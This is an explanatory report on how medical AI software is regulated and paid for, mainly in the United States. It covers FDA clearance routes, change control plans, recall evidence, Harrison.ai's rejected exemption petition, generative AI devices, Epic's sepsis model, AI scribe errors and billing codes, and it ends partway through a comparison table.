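A company seeking FDA clearance for a program that analyzes chest X-rays for lung nodules begins by writing the intended use, which says who will use the program, on which patients and images, and for what. If the program marks possible nodules for a radiologist who reads every X-ray anyway, it is detection software. If the radiologist picks out a spot and the program scores how likely it is to be cancer, it is diagnostic software. If the program moves urgent scans up the queue, it is triage software. The FDA expects different tests for each type.

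The company then picks a predicate. The FDA gives each type of device a three-letter product code, and MYN is the code for "medical image analyzers", which include software that detects lung nodules. The company can choose an older MYN product as its predicate and compare the two products on users, patients, images, output and method.

Next the company tests the program on X-rays that it did not use for training. It needs a reference standard, a trustworthy answer for each image, which might come from a CT scan or a panel of radiologists. It also needs enough images to measure accuracy precisely. If the program marks 85 of 100 nodules, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 77% to 91%. If it marks 340 of 400, the range narrows to about 81% to 88%. For detection software the company often adds a reader study, in which radiologists read the same images with and without the program,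 usually weeks apart so that they don't remember the images.

The device must also meet the special controls for its type. For software that combines detection and diagnosis, PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground* describes rules on how the company verifies its design, tests performance and writes the label. A radiologist can learn from the label, for example, that the company never tested the program on children.

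FDA reviewers can put the submission on hold while the company answers questions or runs more tests. If they find the device substantially equivalent, the company may sell it; otherwise, the company has to try another route.

A program can use quite a new method without changing its route to clearance. In September 2026 DeepHealth announced a 510(k) clearance for software that detects and locates abnormalities on chest X-rays, a purpose the FDA already knew how to test. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), the company built the software on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks.

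Good results in this process are evidence of accuracy, but they don't show how the program does on a scanner model missing from the test set, or whether busy radiologists will act on its marks. CAD did well in tests, but its marks failed to get busy radiologists to respond to them.

### How a chain of predicates can drift

Because each device only has to match the one before it, small losses can add up. Suppose the FDA accepted any program with a sensitivity no more than three percentage points below its predicate's. A program at 90% could lead to one at 87%, then 84%, 81% and 78%. Each would pass, although the FDA might never have accepted the last as equivalent to the first. This example is pessimistic, since companies compete on accuracy, training methods have improved, and most new programs are probably better than their predicates. But the equivalence test does not prevent such a decline,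 and a fixed performance minimum for each type of device would limit it.

The purpose of cleared programs can drift over successive clearances, as their accuracy can. A program that detects one disease may serve as the predicate (the existing device used for comparison) for a program that detects a slightly different disease, in different patients, with a different role in the clinic. The FDA can refuse clearance if the intended use has changed, but it has to decide how much change is too much, and each request covers only the latest change.

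In January 2020 the FDA finalised an order that moved detection software for mammograms, lung nodules and tooth decay from class III to class II. *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* (Ridley) reported that the change would make clearance easier for developers. Older CAD products could now serve as predicates, so a new product could reach the market by showing that it was as good as one with no measurable benefit in American clinics.

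The change removed a large cost, which let more companies compete. It did not remove a working test of usefulness, because the old route had let CAD through too. Many of today's mammography products do more than mark suspicious spots. The FDA lists Hologic's Genius AI Detection 2.0 and DeepHealth's Saige-Dx, both cleared by 510(k) in the summer of 2025, under a code for combined detection and diagnosis.

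### IDx-DR and the autonomous standard

In April 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts the product, now called LumineticsCore, as a landmark on the FDA's list. It was the first AI the agency allowed to give a screening result without a specialist interpreting the image. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software advises either a visit to an eye specialist or another screening in a year.

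No doctor reviews IDx-DR's results, so its pivotal trial (the main study behind the request) had to test the software alone, in the setting where clinics would use it. The company recruited people with diabetes in primary care, had ordinary clinic staff take the photographs, and compared the software's results with independent experts' gradings of more detailed images of the same eyes. Before the trial began, it set the sensitivity and specificity that would count as success.

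The FDA permits the software only for adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, and clinics have to use a specified camera. People who already have symptoms such as blurred vision should see an eye doctor instead. A healthy result applies only to retinopathy, because the software does not look for glaucoma or other eye diseases.

The software also rejects photographs that are too poor to read. This is a safety feature, but it complicates the accuracy figures, because the number of patients who get proper care then depends partly on the clinic. Suppose 100 people have the disease, 10 of them have unreadable photographs, and the software flags 81 of the other 90. Its sensitivity on readable images is 90%. If the clinic sends the 10 to a specialist, 91 of the 100 get proper care. If it sends them home and nobody follows up, only 81 do.

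A trial like this resolves most of the questions about accuracy that remain after a 510(k) review, but it doesn't measure whether patients keep the specialist appointment or whether fewer of them go blind. The trial was feasible because the task was limited to one disease, one kind of photograph and two possible recommendations. A trial of a program that reads whole chest scans for dozens of conditions would need enough patients with each condition.

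### Changing a device after clearance

The FDA's system assumes that a device changes little after it goes on sale. But software often changes, and developers can improve an AI program by training it on new data. A company must normally make a new submission to the FDA for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This process is slow and discourages companies from correcting weaknesses they find.

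A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA agree to a change before the company makes it. The company describes what it will alter, how it will test the result and what score the new version must reach. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If a later change stays within the plan and passes its tests, the company can release it without another submission.

For the chest X-ray program, the plan might allow retraining on images from two more makes of scanner. The company would test each new version on images it had set aside, and release it only if sensitivity was at least 85%, specificity had not fallen and no age group did worse than before. It would then update the label and tell users. Extending the program to rib fractures would be a new use and would need a new 510(k).

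The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019 and Congress wrote them into law in 2022, the Congressional Research Service reports. The agency published final guidance on the plans for AI devices in August 2025, but it accepted the first ones in 2020, according to the law firm Covington's note *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In June 2026 the FDA also published an order in the Federal Register, *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026), for a type of measuring software whose name includes such a plan. Use is still limited, and only 12 of the 86 authorisations that Innolitics covered mentioned a plan.

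A plan's value depends on its tests, which the company runs itself. If the company tries twenty retrained versions on the same images and releases the highest scorer, that version may have won by luck. A good plan would limit how often the company can reuse a test set, or require new images each time. Even then, the FDA would be relying on the company to follow the plan, and would usually learn about a failure only after patients had been exposed to it.

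### How much evidence cleared devices have

Researchers who examined 903 devices from the FDA's list found a reported clinical study for 55.9% of them. Only 12 devices, just over 1%, had evidence from a randomised trial.

The FDA's public summaries can make clinical studies look somewhat scarcer than they are. The agency warns that the summaries leave out most of what a company may submit, so a study missing from a summary could still exist in the file. Some products also have little need for a study on patients. Software that sharpens MRI images can be tested on the images, while software that claims to detect cancer must be tested on patients. Still, a hospital choosing between two products has only the public evidence, which for nearly half the devices shows little about how they perform on patients.

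A separate analysis of 950 devices found 182 recall events involving 60 devices, or about 6% of the total, with an average of three events per affected device. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of FDA authorisation. A recall is a manufacturer's correction or withdrawal of a faulty product, and it may involve only new instructions. In September 2026, for example, FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) listed a correction in which GE HealthCare updated the instructions for its monitoring software.

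Early recalls reflect poorly on FDA review, since a fault that appears within months was probably there when the FDA reviewed the device. But early recalls may make up a large share of the total partly because many of the devices were new. Mesko's yearly totals suggest that the FDA's list reached 950 entries during 2024, and that about a third dated from 2023 or later. Devices that have been on sale for only a year haven't had time for later recalls. To tell whether the first year is the most dangerous, researchers would need to compare recalls per device for each year on the market.

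A 2026 follow-up linked missing clinical information to a higher chance of recall. We would expect this link if clinical studies catch faults before sale, and it is the best support here for asking companies to do more of them. But the link could have other causes. Software inside a large scanner may be cleared without a clinical study and then recalled for a fault in the scanner's hardware. Large manufacturers may report more problems because they have more customers and bigger compliance departments. A fair test would compare devices of the same type and age, with similar numbers of users.

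Recalls are also a poor measure of the errors that matter most in medical AI. If a program crashes or swaps two patients' images, someone notices. If it misses a tumour that the radiologist also misses, the patient may learn of the cancer a year later, and nobody may trace the delay to the software. A drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80% after a hospital buys a new scanner could go unreported for years. The absence of a recall is therefore weak evidence that a device works well.

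### What the FDA can do after a sale

The FDA has powers over devices already on the market. Manufacturers must follow quality rules and report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. The agency can ban a dangerous device, or make the company recall it or notify users. For a class II device, it can require monitoring after sale as one of the special controls.

None of the general duties requires anyone to measure an AI program's accuracy in routine use. The manufacturer often can't, because the hospital holds the images and the later diagnoses. The hospital could, but it would have to follow up patients whose results were normal, which is expensive, and no one pays for it.

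The 2026 spending law gave the FDA 90 days to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor how AI devices perform after deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already urged the FDA to say which legal changes it needed. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure real-world performance. Others think its existing powers are flexible enough, noting that it can exempt whole types of class II device from the 510(k) requirement.

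### Harrison.ai's petition

On October 22, 2025, Harrison.ai, which sells AI for reading scans, petitioned for an exemption under that power for detection, diagnostic and triage software in radiology. A company that already had a 510(k) would no longer need one for each new product. For triage software, the earlier clearance would have to be for triage. For detection and diagnostic software, one clearance for any product of either kind would be enough. In return, the company would monitor its products after sale, train users and be open about how the software worked. The special controls would still apply.

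*Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, a company paper, argues that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. It says AI helps with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, far less than in Europe or Asia-Pacific, and attributes the difference to regulation.

Regulation can't be the whole explanation, because the FDA had already authorised more than a thousand radiology products and hospitals could have bought far more of them than they did. The weak payment described earlier is at least as likely a cause. Harrison.ai's stronger argument is that a program covering one condition saves a radiologist little time, and a company needs many clearances to build one that covers most of a scan. If so, repeated reviews could hold back the most useful products even while the total number of clearances grows.

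The FDA can exempt a class II device if, among other things, users would readily notice a change that made it less safe, or the change would not materially raise the risk of harm. The petitioner argued that radiologists would notice because they look at the same images as the software. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* describes the agency's rejection of this argument on April 1, 2026. When software marks a spot on a screening mammogram, the radiologist often can't tell whether the mark is right without a biopsy. An error may be discovered only after it has contributed to a patient's wrong diagnosis. The experiments on automation bias described earlier support the FDA's position.

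The agency also cited its own records. Over several years, it had put on hold every submission it eventually cleared under one product code for detection or diagnostic software. The reasons always included problems with the company's performance testing or the results. Many of these companies had already won clearance for similar software. This is strong evidence against the petition's central assumption that a company that has passed once knows how to test its next product.

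The holds may mean that reviewers regularly catch weak evidence before a product reaches patients. But if even experienced companies fail at the first attempt every time, the FDA may not be explaining well enough what it wants. The number of holds doesn't show which explanation is right, but knowing what changed between the first submission and the clearance would help. If companies had to narrow their claims or improve their software, the review protected patients, but if they mostly reformatted tables, it caused delay.

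Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would cover small updates and also entirely new products, including ones with novel designs and data sources. The FDA was concerned about monitoring because companies would have judged their own risks and written their own plans, and the petition gave the agency no way to evaluate them.

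In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company reports that it has processed more than 16 million studies in over 20 countries with no serious incidents reported. Any program that reads 16 million scans will have missed some disease, so the lack of reported incidents mostly reflects what people report. Counting complaints would not have detected these misses, but checking a random sample of scans against later diagnoses could have measured them.

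The FDA also had a deadline, because a petition succeeds automatically if the agency doesn't respond within 180 days. It refused this one after 161. As an alternative, it suggested change control plans, which would spare companies repeat submissions for changes to an existing product but would not let them launch new products. The FDA listed another Federal Register notice under the petition's title on September 16, 2026, so the April letter may not be its final decision.

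### Generative AI and drafted reports

The FDA appears to have cleared its first generative AI device without much of the field noticing. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) found a 510(k) dated December 23, 2025 for UpDoc V1.0, which helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. The maker, UpDoc, did not announce the clearance until June 25, 2026, and described the device as the first cleared software to use language models that talk to patients. The Congressional Research Service found no sign of a cleared generative AI device in June 2026, and Mesko still counted none in September.

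According to HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026), patients speak or type to UpDoc's software and receive guidance on adjusting their insulin dose. It is a prescription product, not a general medical chatbot. This narrow purpose probably explains how a new technology could use the 510(k) route.

The conflicting counts may arise because the FDA does not yet label the devices on its list that contain language models. The agency has said it will look for ways to do so, and has encouraged companies to mention the models in their public summaries.

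No second generative device seems to have followed by late November 2026, but several are in progress. The FDA chose a therapy product from the company Limbic for TEMPO, its pilot for digital health devices (Giese, 2026, *Early Lessons on What It Takes*). It has also given breakthrough designations to software that drafts radiology reports. A breakthrough designation gives a company earlier advice and faster review for a device that might improve the treatment or diagnosis of a serious condition, but it does not allow the company to sell the device.

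Cognita's chest X-ray model received a breakthrough device designation in March 2026, reportedly the first for generative AI in radiology. Hall (2026) reported in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* that radiologists worked 18% more efficiently with the model in preliminary data. Harrison.ai announced a designation in late November. Its software compares the new image with earlier ones and the patient's history, then writes a draft for the radiologist to edit and approve.

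In a pilot study, radiologists using a Harrison.ai draft finished their reports in 49% less time. In the company's internal tests on 14 important findings, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. This is promising, but the radiologist still has to accept the extra findings, and the figure doesn't measure how often the drafts described something that wasn't there. Some of the time saved surely came from less typing. If some also came from looking less carefully at the image, the radiologist would be a weaker check on the draft.

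The company says only 16% of breakthrough devices have gained authorisation. Many designations are recent, so some of the other 84% may still be in studies. But a hospital should not treat a designation as a sign that a product is about to arrive.

Software that drafts reports is harder to test than software that draws boxes on an image. A nodule detector is right or wrong about each nodule, but a drafted report can name the wrong lung, invent a comparison with an earlier scan or omit an important finding. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on such devices and asked for comments. The agency proposes judging risk by how much the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by what happens if someone relies on a wrong answer. Covington notes that the FDA does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would need, or how the levels match the existing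 device classes.

Many of these products also run on another company's model, which that company may update at any time, so the device could change without its maker doing anything. The FDA would hold the device maker responsible for the finished product, and it asks whether contracts or technical controls could catch such updates. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file information about their models with the agency, which device makers could cite in their own submissions.

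The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. The FDA refused Harrison.ai's request for a version of this exchange, though this time the agency would presumably keep control of the monitoring. This exchange could get useful tools to patients sooner, but only if someone measures the errors, which current rules rarely require.

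*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, doctors and companies sent hundreds of comments. Formal policy on generative AI may be years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on changes to AI devices in 2019 but did not issue final guidance on change control plans until 2025. In the meantime it accepted plans one device at a time, and it will probably handle generative AI the same way.

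## Medical AI that needs no FDA clearance

The FDA's three routes to market apply only to devices, and much of the software that doctors and patients use is not legally a device. The legal definition, reproduced in the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), covers instruments, machines, implants and similar articles intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or function. The FDA judges intent mainly from the maker's labels, advertising and product features, so two programs with identical code can have different legal status.

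### What Congress left out

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition. The Congressional Research Service lists software for:

- administrative support of a health care facility
- encouraging a healthy lifestyle, if unrelated to any disease
- electronic patient records
- storing, transferring, converting or displaying certain data and results
- clinical decision support, which helps a professional decide about a patient, if it meets four conditions

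A program must meet all four conditions, which the agency explains in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

**It does not analyse images or signals.** Software that processes a medical image, a laboratory instrument's signal or a pattern from a sensor is a device. A pattern means repeated measurements, so the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, while one blood glucose result in a patient's record is ordinary medical information. This condition keeps CAD and HeartFlow's software under FDA review, but a program that works from the radiologist's written report can meet the condition.

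**It uses accepted medical information.** This covers patient information that clinicians normally discuss, such as symptoms and test results, and sources such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies.

**The software supports a professional's judgement.** A program that offers a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat meets this condition, but one that issues a specific diagnosis or instruction does not. Software that advises patients or their carers is a device, regardless of how good its advice is.

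**The professional can check the basis for the advice.** The FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language which data the program uses, how they developed and tested it, and what is missing from a particular patient's record. Software for urgent decisions does not meet this criterion, because the clinician has no time to check it and is more prone to automation bias. In the FDA's examples, a program that ranks cancer drugs meets the criterion because it gives the doctor the full studies and points out those that best match the patient, while a program that ranks depression treatments without doing either is a device.

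### What changed in January 2026

The FDA reissued its guidance on decision support and on wellness products on January 6, 2026. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that the 2022 decision support guidance added conditions not in the statute and held back useful software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) called the new version an incremental update. Gonzalez and Newberger, in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), thought the changes were more than minor and found it unusual that the FDA had not asked for public comment first.

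The main change for decision support concerns programs that give a single recommendation. They still fail the test, but the FDA will not enforce the device rules against them if only one option is clinically appropriate and they meet every other condition. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can now qualify, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours cannot.

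Under this policy, the maker decides whether only one option is appropriate and does not have to ask the FDA. A program that shows one option because it overlooked the others would look the same to a doctor as one that shows the only appropriate option. The policy is also less secure for companies than an exemption, since the FDA could withdraw it without any change in the law.

The wellness guidance now covers wearables that estimate blood pressure, oxygen or glucose without piercing the skin. The maker must not present them as a substitute for a medical device or as a way to manage a disease. A watch may suggest seeing a professional, but it may not name a disease or call a reading abnormal. If it shows values like those used in clinics, the maker must have validated them, though its own testing can be enough. The FDA warns that being covered by the policy does not show that a product is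 safe or effective. Someone whose watch shows 150 over 95 may still treat the number as a medical reading.

### Four hard cases

| Tool | Avoids images and signals? | Uses accepted information? | Supports a professional? | Basis can be checked? | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital sepsis alert | Only without continuous monitoring data | Yes | No, it raises an alarm | No, too urgent | The FDA if the maker applies, otherwise the hospital |
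| AI scribe that only writes the note | Yes | Yes | Makes no recommendation | Only the note itself | The clinician who signs |
| Reference chatbot for doctors | Yes, for typed questions | Depends on its sources | Yes | Depends on what it shows | The maker, then the doctor |
| General chatbot asked by a patient | Yes, for typed questions | Doubtful | No, the user is a patient | No | The maker and the patient |

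Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. The FDA uses a sepsis alert as an example of a medical device, but MedCity News (2026) reported that many hospitals have run sepsis tools the agency never reviewed, because suppliers treated them as general decision support. Bayesian Health did seek clearance for its sepsis tool. The FDA received the request in March 2025 and cleared the tool 420 days later, on April 30, 2026, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database.

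An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. A scribe that only records what the doctor and patient said probably falls under the exclusions for records and administration. If it also suggests a diagnosis, it must meet the conditions for decision support to stay excluded. A scribe that analysed the sound of the patient's cough to diagnose bronchitis would be a device.

Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, makes a similar distinction. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) treats a scribe that summarises a consultation for the doctor to review as outside the device rules. An identical scribe becomes a device if its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A maker can therefore avoid device regulation by limiting its claims, without changing the product.

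A reference chatbot for doctors has the strongest case for exemption if it answers typed questions from guidelines and published studies and links to them. The requirement that a doctor can check the basis for an answer is difficult to meet, because a language model can cite a real study but misstate its result, and the doctor has to open the study to find out. The maker may also know little about the data behind a model it rents from another company. The exemption does not apply if the chatbot is meant to interpret X-rays that doctors upload.

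A general chatbot that advises a patient would fail the decision-support test because the patient is not a professional. But it usually doesn't need to pass that test to avoid clearance, because its maker sells it as a general assistant and not for diagnosis or treatment. UpDoc's insulin software needed clearance because UpDoc sells it for insulin treatment.

OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health or wellness. Doctors' use of general chatbots is harder to measure. In an AMA survey published in February 2025, 66% of physicians said they had used AI in their work in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier. The 66% includes those who used note-writing and billing tools, so the share who consult a general chatbot could be much lower.

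### Epic's sepsis model

In 2018 Epic, which sells electronic health records to hospitals, released a model without FDA clearance that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021 University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model covering 38,455 hospital stays. According to NHLBI, the US heart and lung research institute, 2,552 stays involved sepsis and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It still raised alerts on 18% of patients. If that share applies to the stays, about 6,900 had an alert, and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis.

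Epic had reported much better results, partly because it defined sepsis from billing codes, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The researchers thought these too imprecise to be clinically useful. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert that follows the order adds little.

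Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It beat the first version at every site. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model. But the threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. A hospital that used another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected.

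The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and with them included, the model would have flagged about 42% of cases there in time. Some of them were presumably so ill on arrival that no one needed an alert.

Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one. Neither test measured whether the alerts saved lives, so the harm from the first model is unknown. But FDA review could have caught faults of this kind. Bayesian Health's founder told MedCity News that her company's work with the FDA covered the definition of sepsis, performance in different hospitals, missed cases and alert fatigue. She has an interest in praising a process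 her product passed, but the issues she listed closely match the problems at Michigan.

### Errors in notes written by AI

In August 2026 Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, warned that AI scribes were putting wrong diagnoses and drug names into NHS records. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a patient who was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage, because the scribe left the word "null" out of the test result. Another scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

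Doctors were meant to catch these errors, but patients often found them instead. Many patients don't know there is anything to check. In Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), nearly 90% of people with a recent appointment were unaware of a scribe being used, though many of those appointments may not have involved one. The 44 stories Healthwatch collected show that serious errors get through, but not how often, because people chose whether to answer the survey. Healthwatch also said it was unclear whether scribes make more mistakes than clinicians do.

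Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tried to measure the error rate. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and had an AI model search the 565 resulting notes for errors. The model flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to check. The same model and one from another developer then tried to refute each of these, and a third model settled disagreements. About 31% of the notes contained at least one error that survived this review. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

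The rate depended heavily on how strict the reviewing models were, ranging from 28% to 97% in a sample of the notes. The notes were also drafts that no clinician had corrected, so fewer errors would reach a patient's record. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe vendor that found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes. If those figures are roughly right, the share of notes with invented content is about 11 percentage points higher for AI scribes than for physicians.

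NHS England published a list of 19 scribe suppliers in January 2026, all self-certified, according to Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026). By late August, The Next Web counted 27 products in use. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reported that the MHRA's ruling that most scribes are not medical devices dismayed doctors and patient advocates, because it relies on doctors to judge products they aren't trained to assess. England's health safety investigator announced an inquiry on August 6, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve.

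### Does strict review push people to unreviewed tools?

Suppose a company builds a program that advises patients with chest pain. The program is a medical device, so the company needs evidence and an FDA decision before selling it. But patients can ask a general chatbot about their chest pain. If review delays the specialised program and people use the chatbot instead, review may have made them less safe.

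This can happen only if FDA review holds back narrow tools and general tools avoid it. Both are largely true. Bayesian Health waited 14 months for an FDA decision after years of preparation, while a general chatbot needs no decision. Reimbursement also holds back narrow tools, so faster review would not make all of them available.

The evidence that people switch for this reason is much weaker. Pennell (2026), in *AI- CA Views*, summarises feedback from NHS patients on why they ask tools like ChatGPT for health advice. Their reasons included long waits for GPs, the NHS helpline and physiotherapy. These patients were using AI in place of a person they couldn't reach. A specialised program might have helped some of them, but the feedback doesn't show that a regulator had stopped them from getting one.

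The chatbot would also have to be worse than the program it replaced. That is plausible, because no outside body has tested it for chest pain and its maker can change it at any time. But general models do very well on hard diagnostic cases, and a patient with chest pain may have a problem that a narrow program doesn't cover.

The usual reply is that the two kinds of tool do different jobs. Most devices on the FDA's AI list are radiology software, and people at home don't choose between a chatbot and a program that reads mammograms for a hospital. Epic's model recalculated its scores every 15 minutes for every patient, while a chatbot answers when someone asks. Hospitals that bought an unreviewed sepsis alert chose a narrow tool that the FDA says is a device, so they were not driven to a general one either.

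General chatbots and specialized medical software mostly do different jobs in hospitals, but both can advise patients. Someone with diabetes can ask a general chatbot how much insulin to take, while a company that sells a program for that purpose needs FDA clearance. The January guidance eased the rules for software that advises professionals but still treats software that advises patients on treatment as a device. The gap in regulation is therefore now widest for patients, who are the least able to spot a wrong answer.

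Regulators could reduce the difference in oversight between narrow patient tools and general chatbots by making the tools easier to clear or by reviewing chatbots that give medical advice. Some people have proposed regulating generative AI more like a health care provider than a device, according to the Congressional Research Service. UpDoc's clearance offers a way to test the argument that delaying narrow tools pushes patients towards untested advice. If people who get its software stop asking general chatbots about their insulin, that would support the argument.

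## How billing codes and payment decide what gets used

Once a company is allowed to sell a medical AI tool, a hospital or clinic still has to find the money for it. Companies often announce that a product "has reimbursement" when it has only a billing code. A code identifies a service, and a clinic needs one to put the service on a claim. Coverage is an insurer's agreement to pay for the service, usually only for some patients. Payment is the amount the insurer pays. An insurer can refuse a claim that has a valid code because it considers the software experimental. Even with a code and coverage, a clinic can receive $10 for a service that costs it $25.

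### From a code to a fee

A panel appointed by the AMA decides which services get a CPT code. It grants a permanent code, called Category I, only if the FDA has cleared or approved any device the service depends on and published studies show that the service works. Many doctors across the country must also already provide the service, about as often as its purpose would suggest.

Category III codes are temporary codes for new services that can't yet meet those conditions. The panel asks for much less, such as signs that specialists support the service or that researchers are studying it. The codes expire after five years unless the panel renews them or moves the services to Category I. They have no standard Medicare price for doctors' offices, so Medicare's regional contractors set their own. Many private insurers routinely refuse to pay for them.

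Most Category I services get a standard price. An AMA committee of doctors, usually called the RUC, recommends how many relative value units (RVUs) each service is worth, and CMS decides. The units cover the clinician's work, the costs of running the practice, and malpractice insurance. CMS adjusts them for local costs and multiplies the total by a dollar amount called the conversion factor. Kent, in *The 2027 physician fee schedule final rule*, gives the factor as $33.4009 for 2026 and $32.6286 for 2027. Before the local adjustment, a service worth two units therefore earns $66.80 in 2026 and $65.26 in 2027. The factor falls mostly because Congress granted a 2.5% raise for 2026 only.

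Medicare's method of setting fees suits software badly. CMS builds the practice-cost units mainly from staff time, supplies and equipment, and a program on a remote server uses almost none of these for each extra patient. Most of its cost lies in development and testing, which the vendor recovers through a licence or a charge per use. If CMS leaves that charge out, the fee may not cover what the clinic pays the vendor, but accepting whatever the vendor charges effectively lets the vendor set Medicare's price.

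Medicare pays hospital outpatient departments under a different system, which sorts services into groups and pays one rate for each group. Some groups are price bands for new technology, and CMS can put a service in one before it has much data on what the service costs. AI has done better under this system than in doctors' offices.

### Assistive, augmentative and autonomous

Since 2022 the CPT code set has classified AI by the work it does. The software is assistive if it detects something relevant and leaves the analysis to the doctor, as CAD does when it marks a spot on a mammogram. It is augmentative if it analyses or measures something and produces a clinically meaningful result, as FFRCT does when it estimates blood flow. It is autonomous if it interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a doctor. "Assistive" is narrower here than in ordinary use, where it covers any software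 whose output a doctor must review, including everything CPT calls augmentative.

CPT also divides autonomous software into three levels. At the lowest level, the software offers a diagnosis or treatment options, and a doctor has to act on them. At the middle level, it starts the next step itself but alerts the doctor, who can override it. At the highest level, it goes ahead unless a doctor steps in. The eye-screening software described below is at the lowest level, because someone still has to send the patient to a specialist.

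The classification affects the fee, though it doesn't set it. If no doctor interprets the image, the service has no physician work to count, so the fee has to come almost entirely from practice costs, the part of the formula that handles software worst.

### Autonomous eye screening

IDx-DR, the diabetic eye-screening system that the FDA authorised in 2018, got a dedicated billing code, 92229, in January 2021. The code covers retinal imaging with autonomous analysis and a report at the point of care, and any authorised product of this kind can use it. It went straight into Category I, so the company never had to rely on a temporary code.

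In 2021 CMS left the price to its regional contractors. For 2022 it set a national price of roughly $45 by using the relative value units of an unrelated service, the adjustment of a contact lens, which also involves no physician work.

Whether $45 is enough depends on the clinic's costs and number of patients. Suppose, for illustration, that the camera costs $15,000, the vendor charges $25 per patient, and staff time costs $5 per patient, though contracts vary. The clinic keeps $15 per patient and recovers the price of the camera after 1,000 patients. If the vendor charges $35 instead, the clinic keeps $5 per patient and needs 3,000 patients. The 2027 cut in the conversion factor would take about $1 off the fee if the units stayed the same, which would raise the number of patients needed in the first case from 1,000 to about 1,075.

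A large clinic that screens 500 people a year would break even in two years. A small practice with 150 diabetic patients, half of whom already see an eye doctor, would screen 75 a year and need more than 13 years to break even, which is longer than the camera would last. CAD was a much better investment despite its much lower fee, because mammography clinics had far more patients to spread the cost over and already owned the X-ray machines.

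Some clinics earn more from the AI eye exam than the fee. Many insurers score doctors on how many of their diabetic patients have an eye exam, and pay bonuses for good scores. The software can raise those scores a lot. In a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, which Risa Wolf and colleagues published in 2024, everyone offered the AI exam during a diabetes clinic visit completed it, while 22% of those referred to an eye doctor completed an exam within six months. The trial measured completed exams and was far too small and short to show whether the AI exam preserved anyone's sight. But patients have to complete an exam for it to find disease, and a reader study of accuracy would not have measured this increase in completed exams.

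### Coronary plaque analysis

Plaque analysis, the other service, uses software to measure the amount and type of fatty and calcified deposits in the heart's arteries on a CT scan. Unlike FFRCT, which estimates whether a narrowing restricts blood flow, it measures deposits even if they don't yet restrict flow. Based on the result, a doctor might prescribe a stronger cholesterol drug.

The AMA created temporary codes for the service in 2021, and most of Medicare's regional contractors began covering it in late 2024 for certain patients with symptoms. A permanent code, 75577, replaced the temporary ones on January 1, 2026. Medicare's rate in hospital outpatient departments has been about $950.

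| | Autonomous eye screening | Coronary plaque analysis |
|---|---|---|
| CPT's term for the AI | Autonomous | Augmentative |
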